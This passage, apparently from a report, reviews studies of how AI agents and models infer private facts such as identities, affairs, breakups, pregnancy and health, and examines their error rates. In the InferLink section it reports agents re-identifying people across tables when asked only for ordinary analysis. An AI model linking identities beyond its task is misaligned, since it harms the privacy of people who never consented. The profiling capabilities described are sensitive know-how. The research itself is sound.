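Other people's data can also reveal a person's movements. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes an experiment that predicted where people would go using only the movements of their friends, or only those of strangers who had been at the same places. Friends' movements gave better predictions overall, but data from enough strangers could sometimes outperform data from a few friends.

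### Linking an account under another name

A person may also have written openly about an event under another name. Lermen and colleagues tested how well a system can find a pseudonymous account starting from a known person.

Researchers used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had their system match the accounts to the profiles. The system compares what the text in each reveals about its author and gives no match when it is unsure.

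The language model method reached 68% recall at 90% precision when it had 1,000 forum accounts to choose from, and recall fell to 55% with 89,000 accounts. An older method that used no language model found almost nobody at 90% precision.

People who write more are easier to match across accounts. In one test, researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and treated each set as a separate account. At 90% precision, their system matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more.

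In these tests, every person had an account to find. In real life many people have none, and a system that names one for them anyway produces a false positive. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = *m* × *r* / (*m* × *r* + *m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

Here *m* is the share of people who have an account among the candidates. The system finds the right account for a share *r* of them and picks a wrong one for a share *w*. Among people with no account there, it still picks one for a share *f*.

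With invented values of 50% for *r* and 5% for both *w* and *f*, precision is 91% if everyone has an account and 50% if only one person in ten does. Precision falls for the same reason as in the example of Ines, where the base rate was also low. A system can compensate by answering only when it is very confident, which lowers recall. For split Reddit histories, the researchers calculated that their system would still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account.

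Recall is probably lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their two accounts, so they may not have been careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should be similar for other people.

The researchers also tested an agent on a case they had not set up themselves, using interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists, the agent identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The researchers judged these matches by hand and could not fully confirm them.

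Linking a person to the wrong account can do more damage than misreading a cue. If the system matched Dorota to a stranger's account, anything the stranger had written about a divorce would look like Dorota's own disclosure, and a reader would have less reason to doubt it than a guess based on holiday photographs.

### Links that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify someone while doing a different task. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called InferLink. Each test contains two tables of ten invented people. One table is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. No shared column identifies that person directly, but a few unusual values together do.

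The researchers gave the agent the same tables with three kinds of request. The first asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. The second asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked it to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. The results below are the share of 60 tests in which the agent identified the right person.

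| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 linked records across the two tables in about three-quarters of cases where nobody had asked it to. This is partly because every task needed both tables, so an agent that matched records may simply have been doing the analysis thoroughly. The link does not seem to have been necessary, though, because GPT-5 rarely made it and still completed most of the tasks. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates sharply, but the models also did somewhat worse on ordinary work. Tables of ten people with one clear match are also much easier to link than real records, which contain many near-duplicates.

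To test agents on larger and messier data, Ko and colleagues revisited two famous failures of anonymisation. In the first, researchers in 2008 matched anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to named people. Ko and colleagues gave agents a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records the ratings came from. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time and often did not settle on a single record. With four or more ratings, both models were right more than 90% of the time.

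The second was a set of search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named a specific person for ten of them, and the researchers corroborated each name with public evidence. They had picked promising histories, so this 25% rate can't be applied to all the users. A similar attempt on 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations produced one confirmed identity, from a group of no more than 12 possible users.

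Once a search history has a name attached, its old queries about health, money, legal disputes or family crises can be read as evidence about that person's life. Someone who looked up divorce lawyers in spring 2006 could now appear to have had a failing marriage at the time, even if they were searching on a friend's behalf.

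## Breakups, affairs and family: tests on real people

Couples leave traces in data even when neither partner writes about the relationship. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner on their profiles. They hid the partner's identity and tried to recover it using only each user's friend list and the links among those friends. Every user had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would be right at most 2% of the time.

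An obvious guess is the friend who shares the most friends with the user. It was right in 24.7% of cases. Often it lands on a colleague or an old classmate, because everyone in a workplace or a university year shares dozens of friends with everyone else. A spouse may have fewer friends in common with the user, but they come from separate parts of the user's life. Backstrom and Kleinberg called this property *dispersion* and measured it by counting pairs:

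dispersion = number of pairs of mutual friends who are not friends with each other and have no friend in common among the user's other friends

Suppose Dorota shares 12 friends with a colleague, all of them from the clinic and all friends with one another. No pair counts, so the dispersion is 0. She shares only four with her husband: her sister, a running partner, a school friend and a neighbour. None of them are connected, so they form six unconnected pairs and the dispersion is 6. The researchers then divided the dispersion by the number of mutual friends, which gives 6/4 = 1.5 for the husband and 0/12 = 0 for the colleague.

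Picking the friend with the highest score identified the partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version, which gives more weight to mutual friends who themselves score highly, was right for 50.6% of users overall and 60.7% of married users, but only 34.4% of those who listed themselves as "in a relationship". For that last group, picking the friend whose profile the user had viewed most often worked better, at 44.1%, but outsiders cannot see who views whose profile.

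Everyone in the test had a partner, so the result does not show how well the method would tell couples from single people. Backstrom and Kleinberg also found that relationships with high dispersion were more likely to last. Dispersion could therefore improve forecasts of a breakup, but it would be slow to detect one that had already happened. Dorota's husband still knows her sister and her neighbour, and if nobody has removed anyone from a friend list, her network looks the same in October as it did in February.

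In 2021 Seraj, Blackburn and Pennebaker analysed about a million posts by 6,803 Reddit users who had written about a breakup, covering the two years around it. On average, the users' language began to change about three months before the breakup. They wrote "I" and "we" more often, used more words associated with making sense of things, and wrote less analytically. The changes peaked in the week of the breakup and faded over the following six months. They also appeared in forums unrelated to relationships.

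A shift that is clear in an average over thousands of people may be invisible in one person's posts. Everyone in this study had also disclosed the breakup on Reddit. Seraj and colleagues found similar patterns around divorces and other upheavals, so the shift suggests that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem. Its likelihood ratio may be well above 1 for a breakup versus an ordinary year, but close to 1 for a breakup versus another personal crisis.

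### Dossiers on volunteers

For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published on 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues built an agent and tested it on the private lives of real people. The agent writes a *dossier*, a profile of one named person assembled from many sources. It could use only sources that anyone can query online.

According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, these sources included social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, some of which contain leaked data. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems. It started with the volunteer's name and enough other details to distinguish them from people with the same name, which removed a common source of error.

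Information that anyone can query includes more than what people have made public themselves. For example, an agent that finds someone's address in a shop's leaked customer records has found something the person never disclosed, but it has not inferred it. The study's results therefore mix published, leaked and inferred facts.

About 140 volunteers took part. The study passed an ethics review and the volunteers gave informed consent, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. But the volunteers could consent only for themselves, and the agent also wrote about their parents, partners and former partners. Paleka and colleagues withheld the details of how the agent works because of the risk of misuse.

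An average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Of the roughly 140 volunteers, 89 read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The median volunteer estimated that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. For a separate comparison, the researchers hired investigators at an average of $72 an hour. At that rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,160. Few of the volunteers had probably worked as investigators, so their estimate is weaker evidence about cost than the comparison.

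### The contest with professional investigators

For that comparison, three professional investigators and the agent answered the same 88 questions about seven volunteers. Antipov reports that the questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, homes and other biographical details. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. Each investigation took them about four hours and cost $284 on average. They answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16, and with average spending of $70 it answered 78%. It also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators had answered correctly.

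The rules put the investigators at a disadvantage by barring them from interviewing anyone, visiting any places or using some sources that are unavailable online. A neighbour could confirm in two minutes that Dorota's husband has moved out, whereas an agent restricted to online sources might search for days without finding out. The contest therefore compares people and software only on online research. That is still the relevant comparison for a curious stranger, who would never pay an investigator to knock on doors.

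Seven people is a very small sample, and 88 questions do not make up for it. Questions about one person depend on the same traces, so someone with a busy online life may be easy to answer for on nearly every question. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of questions by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (questions per person − 1) × correlation between answers about the same person

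The test has about 12.6 questions per person. If the correlation were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 11.6 × 0.2 = 3.3, and the 88 questions would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The margin of error around a score of 55% would then be about 19 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if the answers were independent.

The gap between 55% and 78% is more reliable than either figure alone, because the agent and the investigators were given the same questions about the same people. But the 78% could be far off for people unlike the seven. The score also doesn't show whether the agent admitted that it didn't know the other answers or gave wrong ones with equal confidence, which would be much more dangerous.

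### An affair in two timelines

The paper reproduces short passages from several dossiers, with the volunteers' comments. In one dossier, the agent wrote that the volunteer's relationship with their partner might go back to 2017. It also placed a relationship with an ex-partner between 2017 and 2019. The volunteer replied that the connection was correct and that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden".

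Each date might have seemed harmless to whoever left the traces behind it. The secret was the overlap, which an observer can see only after working out when both relationships took place. In the passages from the paper, the agent gives only dates, and the volunteer supplies the word "infidelity". The same dates could have other explanations. For example, the couple might have been friends for two years before becoming partners, or the earlier relationship might have been open. Unlike the volunteer, a stranger reading the dossier would have had to guess which explanation was true.

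Inferences from overlapping dates are also unreliable when the overlap is short. Suppose that Marek, an invented teacher, ended one relationship three months before he began another. An agent estimates both dates from photographs and comments, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of four months. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 months. The true gap is about half of that, so the agent would find an overlap about 30% of the time, even though Marek did not cheat. A two-year overlap, like the one the volunteer's dates allow, is much less likely to result from small dating errors, though one misread photograph from 2017 could still produce it.

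Other passages show that a volunteer's surprise is a poor guide to whether the agent inferred a fact or found it. One volunteer believed that no website recorded his home address. The agent inferred it from his family's e-mail domain, which contained a shortened form of the street name and the house number but not the full address.

Another volunteer was surprised that the agent had linked her to her father, a colonel, because neither of them had ever written publicly about the relationship. But someone else may have, for instance in an article that named the colonel's children. In that case the agent found a published statement that neither of them had made.

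A third dossier said that a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The dossier's wording resembles a published missing-person notice. If the agent used such a notice, anyone who knew the father's name could have found it online, and the agent's contribution would have been to connect him with his child.

Paleka and colleagues write that the agent "occasionally" recovers evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. These cases show that it can find such evidence, but not how often it succeeds. To calculate its recall for affairs, researchers would need to know how many volunteers had had one, including those whose affairs it missed. To calculate its precision, they would need to count the times it wrongly suggested one. The volunteer who confirmed the overlap counts towards both rates, but one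 confirmed case is not enough to calculate either.

### How often the dossiers were wrong

The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. According to Antipov, 80% saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find. 爱范儿 describes these facts as shocking, which is a different reaction, since someone may be impressed that an agent found an old exam result without being upset about it. The median volunteer counted 11 such findings, and 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

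People know their own lives better than any outside judge, so they are good at spotting errors. They are less reliable about things they would rather not admit, and they may not know everything about their relatives. An average score of 8.2 doesn't mean 82% precision, because each score covers a long document, and a volunteer might take off two points for one hurtful mistake or for a dozen trivial ones.

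The sample is also unrepresentative of the public. People hiding an affair have a good reason to avoid such a study, and those who are curious about privacy or comfortable with technology have more reason to volunteer. About 51 of the 140 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire. If none of them had found a surprising fact, the share among all volunteers would be about 51%, and if all of them had, it would be 87%. The missing answers alone could therefore change the 80% figure considerably, apart from any effect of how volunteers differ from other people.

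A closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confidently judged true or false. Almost 97% of all the volunteers had found at least one error. Even a low error rate makes at least one error likely in a long document. If each statement independently had a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements would be free of errors only 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 3% of the time.

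A dossier can also have a low overall error rate when many of its inferences are wrong. In an invented example, an agent compiles a dossier of 200 statements. It looks up 190 of them, such as schools, jobs and race results, and gets 1% wrong. It infers the other ten, which concern partners, health and money, and gets 40% wrong. About 1.9 + 4 = 5.9 of the statements are false, or 3%. A reader who learned that 97% of the dossier was true might reasonably trust its guess about an affair, even though four in ten guesses of that kind were wrong. The same could happen in any dossier where easy facts greatly outnumber hard ones.

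爱范儿 describes two of the mistakes. In one, a family had made a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent identified the page as the profile of the volunteer's sister. In the other, the agent falsely accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin somebody's career. An agent can make this kind of false accusation by treating a missing record as evidence. If it finds no trace of a prize, the prize may be invented, but the awarding body may also have taken its old pages offline. As with Dorota's missing anniversary post, a missing record is evidence against a claim only if the record would very probably exist had the claim been true.

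Of the false statements the study assessed, 13% could cause serious harm. If the same share applied to the 20 dossiers, where 3% of statements were false, about one statement in 250 would be both false and potentially seriously harmful. A 12,800-word dossier could easily contain 250 statements. The reader could not pick out the harmful one, and the accurate pages around it would make it more believable.

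### Counting facts about academics

*Profiling for Pennies* reports a similar advantage for agents in a narrower setting. Chen and colleagues randomly chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent by e-mail. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, received only each person's full name and main affiliation, then searched the web in several rounds, adding, correcting or deleting facts. Reviewers checked every fact by hand and removed duplicates.

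The researchers ran the agent with several underlying models and compared it with ordinary chatbots and human experts. The numbers of false facts in the table are approximate because they are the average number of facts multiplied by the error rate.

| | Facts per person | Accuracy | False facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 minutes |
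| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise their result as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for less than $3. Among these versions of the agent, only the one using GPT-4o was both that accurate and that fast, and it found 70 facts. The Gemini 2.5 Pro version found 96 but took longer than the human experts. The GPT-4.1 version produced the longest profiles, but about a fifth of what it added was false, which left about 80 true facts against Gemini's 89. Ranking the systems by unchecked fact counts would therefore have wrongly put GPT-4.1 first.

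Human experts made no errors, but they spent only about 18 minutes on each person, while the investigators in Paleka and colleagues' contest took about four hours. The agent may have found more facts partly because the experts stopped once they had a usable profile, while the agent kept collecting small details.

Accuracy also varied widely across the 17 categories of personal information, from 59% to 100% for the Gemini version and from 21% to 100% for the GPT-4.1 version. A system can therefore have a high average and still do badly on the category a reader cares about. For example, someone checking on a former spouse would learn little from a 93% average dominated by publications and job titles.

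Academics are unusually easy to profile because universities, conferences and journals publish their names, employers and career moves in an orderly form. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case whose facts people could check. Dorota's running club and her sister's comments provide less information, in a messier form. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably find more and make fewer mistakes on the same 30 people.

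The 93% includes both facts that were already written down and facts that the agent inferred. A system could reach most of that figure by collecting written facts about papers and prizes, without inferring anything about anyone's private life. The $3 price is also hard to compare with the $16 to $70 in the contest, because the contest asked intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, while Chen and colleagues' agent received credit for any true fact it could find.

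### What a test of hidden breakups would need

None of the main results in these studies is specific to breakups that people had kept to themselves. Backstrom and Kleinberg started with couples who had announced their relationship, and Seraj and colleagues started with people who later wrote about their breakup. Chen and colleagues counted facts of every kind, and press accounts of Paleka and colleagues' contest give one score for all 88 questions.

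The overlapping relationships are the closest case, but the agent was reconstructing events several years after they happened, when both relationships had left traces and one had ended. An observer looking at Dorota in October has seven months of mostly ambiguous evidence and no later events to help interpret it, so an agent that reconstructs a past affair well might still miss a recent separation.

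A proper test would include people who had separated without announcing it, people who were still together, and the date of each separation. Researchers would run the agent at several points in time and record when it first suggested that someone had separated, and how often it suggested this about people who were still together. Recruiting people with unannounced separations would be difficult, because they would have to tell the researchers their secret, which would also concern their former partners.

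The test would need a large group of couples who were still together. Suppose that 1% of couples in a population have separated in the past few months without announcing it, and that the agent detects 60% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.6% of the other couples, about half of the couples it flags will have separated. If researchers tested it on 89 intact couples, the same as the number of volunteers who read their dossiers, and saw no false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 15% of the couples it flagged would have separated.

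## Pregnancy and illness: what the tests show

The best-known story about software detecting a private life event comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article about the American retailer Target. A man complained angrily at a Target store near Minneapolis that the company had mailed coupons for maternity clothes and nursery furniture to his daughter, who was still in high school. The manager apologised, then phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had learned from his daughter that she was pregnant and due in August, and he felt that he owed the manager an apology.

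### What lies behind the Target story

Duhigg had much better evidence for the pregnancy model than for the angry father, because he interviewed Andrew Pole, the statistician who built it. Birth records are usually public in the United States, so companies flood parents with advertising as soon as a child is born, and Target wanted to reach them months earlier. Pole began with customers who had disclosed their due dates on the company's baby-shower registry. He studied how their shopping changed as the date approached, and found about 25 products that together let him give a shopper a pregnancy score and a rough due date. He then scored every regular female customer in Target's national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

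Pole had also described the project in an October 2010 talk at the Predictive Analytics World conference. Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012) mentions that the talk covered predicting when a woman is due. Piatetsky's *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (2014) reprints an account by Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak. So the model almost certainly existed, but neither Duhigg nor Siegel reports its measured accuracy. The 87% figure in Duhigg's article comes from a Target employee's example about a fictional shopper.

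The story about the teenager has a single source, an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" but refused to identify the inaccuracies, so its denial is weak evidence too.

Even if the conversation took place, nothing in it shows that Pole's model selected the coupons. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), an essay in the AI Incident Database, points out that coupons mailed at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers, and that some of their fathers would complain. The story doesn't cover pregnant girls who received no coupons or women who received them but were not pregnant, so it can't be used to estimate the model's precision or recall.

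Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, makes a similar argument, citing Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built such systems for retailers. According to Duhigg, Target began mixing baby products with unrelated items, such as lawn mowers and wine glasses, so that pregnant women would not feel spied on. Fung suggests a simpler reason, that the company knew many recipients weren't pregnant.

Siegel also doubts the story because Target mixed its advertisements to disguise them, and a disguised mailing should not have alarmed the father. This objection is weaker than the others because, in Duhigg's account, Target started disguising its mailings only after tests showed that some women reacted badly. The coupons in the story may have gone out before then.

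Pole's starting data are another reason for doubt, because women who join a baby-shower registry have decided to tell people they are pregnant. They may shop quite differently from a schoolgirl who is hiding a pregnancy from her father. A model that learned only from women on the registry could work well on similar women and still miss those who most want to hide a pregnancy.

The story spread anyway. A Forbes headline stated it as fact, and Slate's *What’s Even Creepier Than Target Guessing That You’re Pregnant?* (2014) still said the model had correctly inferred the pregnancy.

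### Pregnancy in Facebook posts

Unlike Duhigg, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had medical records showing when each woman was pregnant. For *Studying social media language changes associated with pregnancy status, trimester, and parity* (2020), Guntuku, Gaulton and colleagues recruited patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They studied 471 women who had given birth in the university's health system and had posted before, during and after the pregnancy. The women had written about 505,000 posts in total.

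The researchers sorted the vocabulary into 200 topics, each a cluster of words that tend to occur together. They trained a classifier on the topics in posts by 80% of the women and tested it on the other 20%, about 94 women. The classifier had to distinguish a woman's first three months of pregnancy from either the three months before conception or a random three-month period. The periods being compared came from the same women, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising the sort of woman more likely to be pregnant.

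Guntuku and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 0.63 at distinguishing pregnancy from the months before conception and 0.64 at distinguishing it from a random period. It scored only 0.44 at telling two random periods apart, so its results reflected something about pregnancy, not just the passing of time. Still, the researchers conclude that Facebook posts predict pregnancy "only slightly better than chance".

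To see what this means for early detection, suppose precision and recall were both 64%. Half the periods in the test were pregnancies, so the classifier would have flagged 64% of the pregnant periods and 36% of the others. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. In a group where 3% of women are in early pregnancy, a flagged woman's probability of being pregnant would rise from 3% to about 5%.

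The researchers knew the date of conception from the records, but an observer wouldn't know which three months to examine. A woman who is not pregnant has a 36% chance of being wrongly flagged as pregnant in each three-month period. If the observer checks four separate periods in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.64⁴, or 83%. The method also needs three months of posts, so it gives its answer around the time when many women start telling people they are pregnant.

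Some of the women mentioned their pregnancies in their posts. One asked whether pregnant women could drink wine. The published method includes no step for removing such posts, so the classifier had disclosures to use, but it still did only slightly better than chance. Earlier research on Twitter, which Guntuku and colleagues cite, had searched for disclosures by looking for women who announced their pregnancies there.

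The classifier only counted words. A current language model could use the meaning of a whole sentence about giving up wine, not just the word "wine," and compare a woman's posts with those she wrote a year earlier. It would probably do better, but Guntuku and colleagues' result does not show by how much.

### Guesses from the contents of a phone

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of language models on much more intimate material. The researchers built Priva-See, an app that asks for the same permissions as popular social media apps and shows users what a model infers from the data. The participants were 465 adults in the United States, who were paid $15 each.

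The app collected each person's current location, up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and ten photographs it selected as likely to be sensitive. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, analysed the text, and a related model analysed the pictures. Another step then chose the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The whole process took less than three minutes on average.

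Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Accuracy varied with the evidence the model cited in its reasoning. It was highest, at 62.3%, when the model mentioned telephone area codes, and it was 59.3% when the model mentioned the calendar. An area code is mostly a clue to where someone has lived, so the highest figure probably has little to do with health.

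Of about 2,325 guesses, 198 concerned medical conditions, 61 concerned mental health and six concerned reproductive health. Radway and colleagues give no separate accuracy for any of these groups. The overall accuracy of 48.8% isn't a substitute, because most of the guesses were about easier subjects such as location, work and hobbies.

The published examples show that some of the accurate health guesses needed little inference. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the model inferred that the participant had ADHD.

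Another participant's calendar contained a person's name followed by the word "Ultrasound", and the model took this as a possible sign of pregnancy. The participant's sister-in-law was indeed pregnant, but she had not installed the app or agreed to the study. Doctors also use ultrasound to examine the gallbladder and thyroid, so the model could easily have guessed wrong from the same entry in another calendar.

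Cautious wording may have made the guesses look better than they were. About 24% of them concerned "you or someone close to you", which is much easier to get right than a statement about one person. Suppose a condition affects one person in a hundred, and the user has 20 close friends and relatives. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these 21 people has it is 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%. In this example, the vague guess is 19 times as likely to be true as the specific one, even with no evidence for either.

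Radway and colleagues also sorted participants' explanations of what was wrong with the other guesses. A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, but two other kinds matter more for life events:

- *Wrong date.* In 18.7% of errors the model misjudged the timing. One participant said they had been involved in something but no longer were.
- *Wrong person.* In 11.9% of errors the guess was true of somebody else, such as a husband.

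Participants in the Priva-See study were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. By contrast, an earlier study that Radway and colleagues cite found that people think accurate guesses are creepy. When an accurate guess made a Priva-See participant uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was sensitive. For example, one participant whom the model had linked to addiction recovery worried about exposing people they knew who were in recovery.

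Afterwards, participants were less willing to grant apps access to each of the four kinds of data, and the drop was largest for photographs. About half said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they would not, and 13 people became more willing to share. Participants were stating their intentions to researchers who were plainly concerned about privacy, and they may behave differently the next time an app requests access.

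Radway and colleagues describe their accuracy as a lower bound on what a large company could achieve, since the company would have more data and better models. That is plausible for the company that runs the app. An outsider who can see only someone's public posts also has better models, but can't see the person's calendar.

### Reading teenagers' messages

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models can judge adolescents' mental health from their private messages. Eighty teenagers from a study of depression and suicide risk donated their Instagram direct messages, about 2.4 million in total, and answered questionnaires about their experiences over the past month. The researchers ran ten open models on their own secure computers to predict each teenager's answers from 30 days of messages.

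The eight questionnaires covered matters such as online discrimination, support from friends and whether social media disturbed sleep, and the models were not asked to diagnose anything. The table shows the results for the researchers' best method, which searched each archive for everyday phrases teenagers might use about each subject. The errors are the share of questions for which the models missed the exact answer. The correlation compares the predicted and reported scores for a whole questionnaire, and a value near zero means the predictions did not separate high scorers from low scorers.

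| Subject of the questionnaire | Exact answer missed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on social media | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| Bad treatment by peers | 25.1% | 0.27 |
| Talking online about mental health | 62.0% | 0.38 |
| Problematic internet use | 66.4% | −0.23 |
| Support from friends and followers | 71.8% | −0.22 |
| Social media and sleep | 75.6% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 78.0% | −0.14 |
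| Feeling of belonging | 84.1% | 0.05 |

The error rates are hard to compare between rows because some questions have more possible answers than others. The questions on belonging have seven, so random guessing would be wrong about 86% of the time, and the models did only slightly better. The correlations are a fairer comparison. They were clearly positive only for the first three subjects, and even those were modest.

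Those three subjects occur in the messages themselves, as when somebody insults a teenager or a teenager writes about feeling suicidal. The other five depend largely on how the teenager experienced what happened, which the messages may not record.

Scores close to the right answers could hide the failure. On comparing oneself with others, the models' total scores were on average 83% of the way to a perfect match, but their correlation with the correct scores was negative. A model can get this result by predicting something near the average for everyone.

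Ding and colleagues then examined 204 *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. In the bad predictions, the models often found relevant messages and misread what they showed:

- *Support offered, not felt.* A teenager's friends had listened and offered help, so a model predicted a support score of 3.8. The teenager had reported 0.
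- *Affection taken for belonging.* Affectionate emojis and frequent chat led a model to give the maximum score of 7 for belonging to a teenager who had reported 2.
- *The wrong person's troubles.* A model added friends' disclosures to the teenager's own, and predicted 3.5 for talking about mental health where the true score was 0.
- *Silence taken for absence.* A model found no message that linked social media to anxiety or withdrawal, so it predicted 0 for problematic use. The teenager had reported 3.33.

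The last mistake resembles reading too much into Dorota's missing anniversary post. Some traces included a note that the evidence was insufficient but still ended with a low score, as if "unknown" meant "no".

A trace is the model's own account of its reasoning and may not match the process that produced the answer. To protect the teenagers, the researchers also never read the messages, and a program replaced quotations in the traces with short descriptions. They could therefore see that a model had inferred too much from a supportive message, but not whether it had misreported the message.

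Stronger models would probably search the archives better and mistake one person for another less often. Ding and colleagues argue that these models would still face the same limit, because a model cannot find a feeling in messages where nobody expressed it. This argument applies less well to facts such as diagnoses, which usually leave traces outside the person's mind.

Priva-See and *Seeing Is Not Knowing* both used data that strangers can't see, so they are only indirect evidence about inference from public cues. The kinds of error they found would probably apply to public posts, which also mix up people, dates and feelings, but the error rates would not. Public posts generally contain less than a calendar or a private conversation, though people may say things in public, or under another name, that they never send to a friend. Ding and colleagues leave public posts to future research.

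Neither those two studies nor Guntuku and colleagues tested whether a model can detect an unannounced pregnancy or illness from public material alone. SopriBench included health among its attributes, but its users were invented.

### Why illness is harder to infer than pregnancy

Pregnancy follows one timetable. If an observer guesses in March that Ines is pregnant, there should be a baby by the end of the year, and each month adds evidence for or against the guess. The timetable also let Pole estimate a due date, because the women on the registry were going through similar stages in the same order. Most illnesses have no such schedule. Some last a week, others last a lifetime, and many come and go.

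The same cue can also point to many illnesses, or have nothing to do with illness. In an invented example, Henrik is missing from his choir's photographs for two months, and another singer writes that everyone is thinking of him. He may have had an operation, but he may also be depressed, be nursing a dying parent or have lost his driving licence.

Suppose an observer reasonably thinks there is a 60% chance that Henrik is ill. That 60% might be made up of 20% for an operation, 15% for depression, 10% for cancer and 15% for everything else. Henrik is then probably ill, but no specific diagnosis is more than 20% likely. A model may well name one anyway, because a specific answer sounds more useful. Most individual diagnoses are also much rarer than pregnancy is among women of childbearing age, which makes false positives more common.

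Medical cues can be ambiguous. In one Priva-See example, the model found repeated calendar entries for Ozempic and listed type 2 diabetes and weight loss as possible reasons for taking it. In another, it found a rheumatology centre among a participant's contacts and guessed that the participant or someone close to them had rheumatoid arthritis. The participant rated that guess as accurate, but someone who cleans the centre's offices might have the same contact.

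An observer may also suspect an illness before a doctor has diagnosed it. In that case, unlike with a separation, even the person concerned cannot say whether the guess is right.

### What a wrong guess costs

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on who pays for the errors. Harford notes that a model can be very profitable without being very accurate, and Target's coupons are a good example. Suppose a mailing costs 50 cents and brings in an average of $20 from each pregnant recipient and nothing from the rest. The retailer makes money whenever

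probability of pregnancy > cost / gain = 0.50 / 20 = 2.5%

A retailer could profitably mail coupons to a group of women of whom 29 in 30 were not pregnant. Most of the 29 would throw the coupons away. But one of them may have had a miscarriage in the spring, in which case the guess was right when her shopping changed and is now out of date.

An employer who acted on the same probability could do far more damage. If Ines's manager believes she is pregnant and promotes somebody else, she loses the promotion whether or not the guess is right. She will probably never learn the reason, so she cannot correct a wrong guess. The manager may not think of it as a health decision, although Ines would never have shown the firm her medical records, which many countries protect by law.

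A false belief that someone is pregnant becomes obviously wrong within months, but a false belief that someone has depression or a drinking problem can last for years because there is no simple way to disprove it. People may take a denial as a sign of shame, and offering medical evidence means disclosing real facts about one's health.

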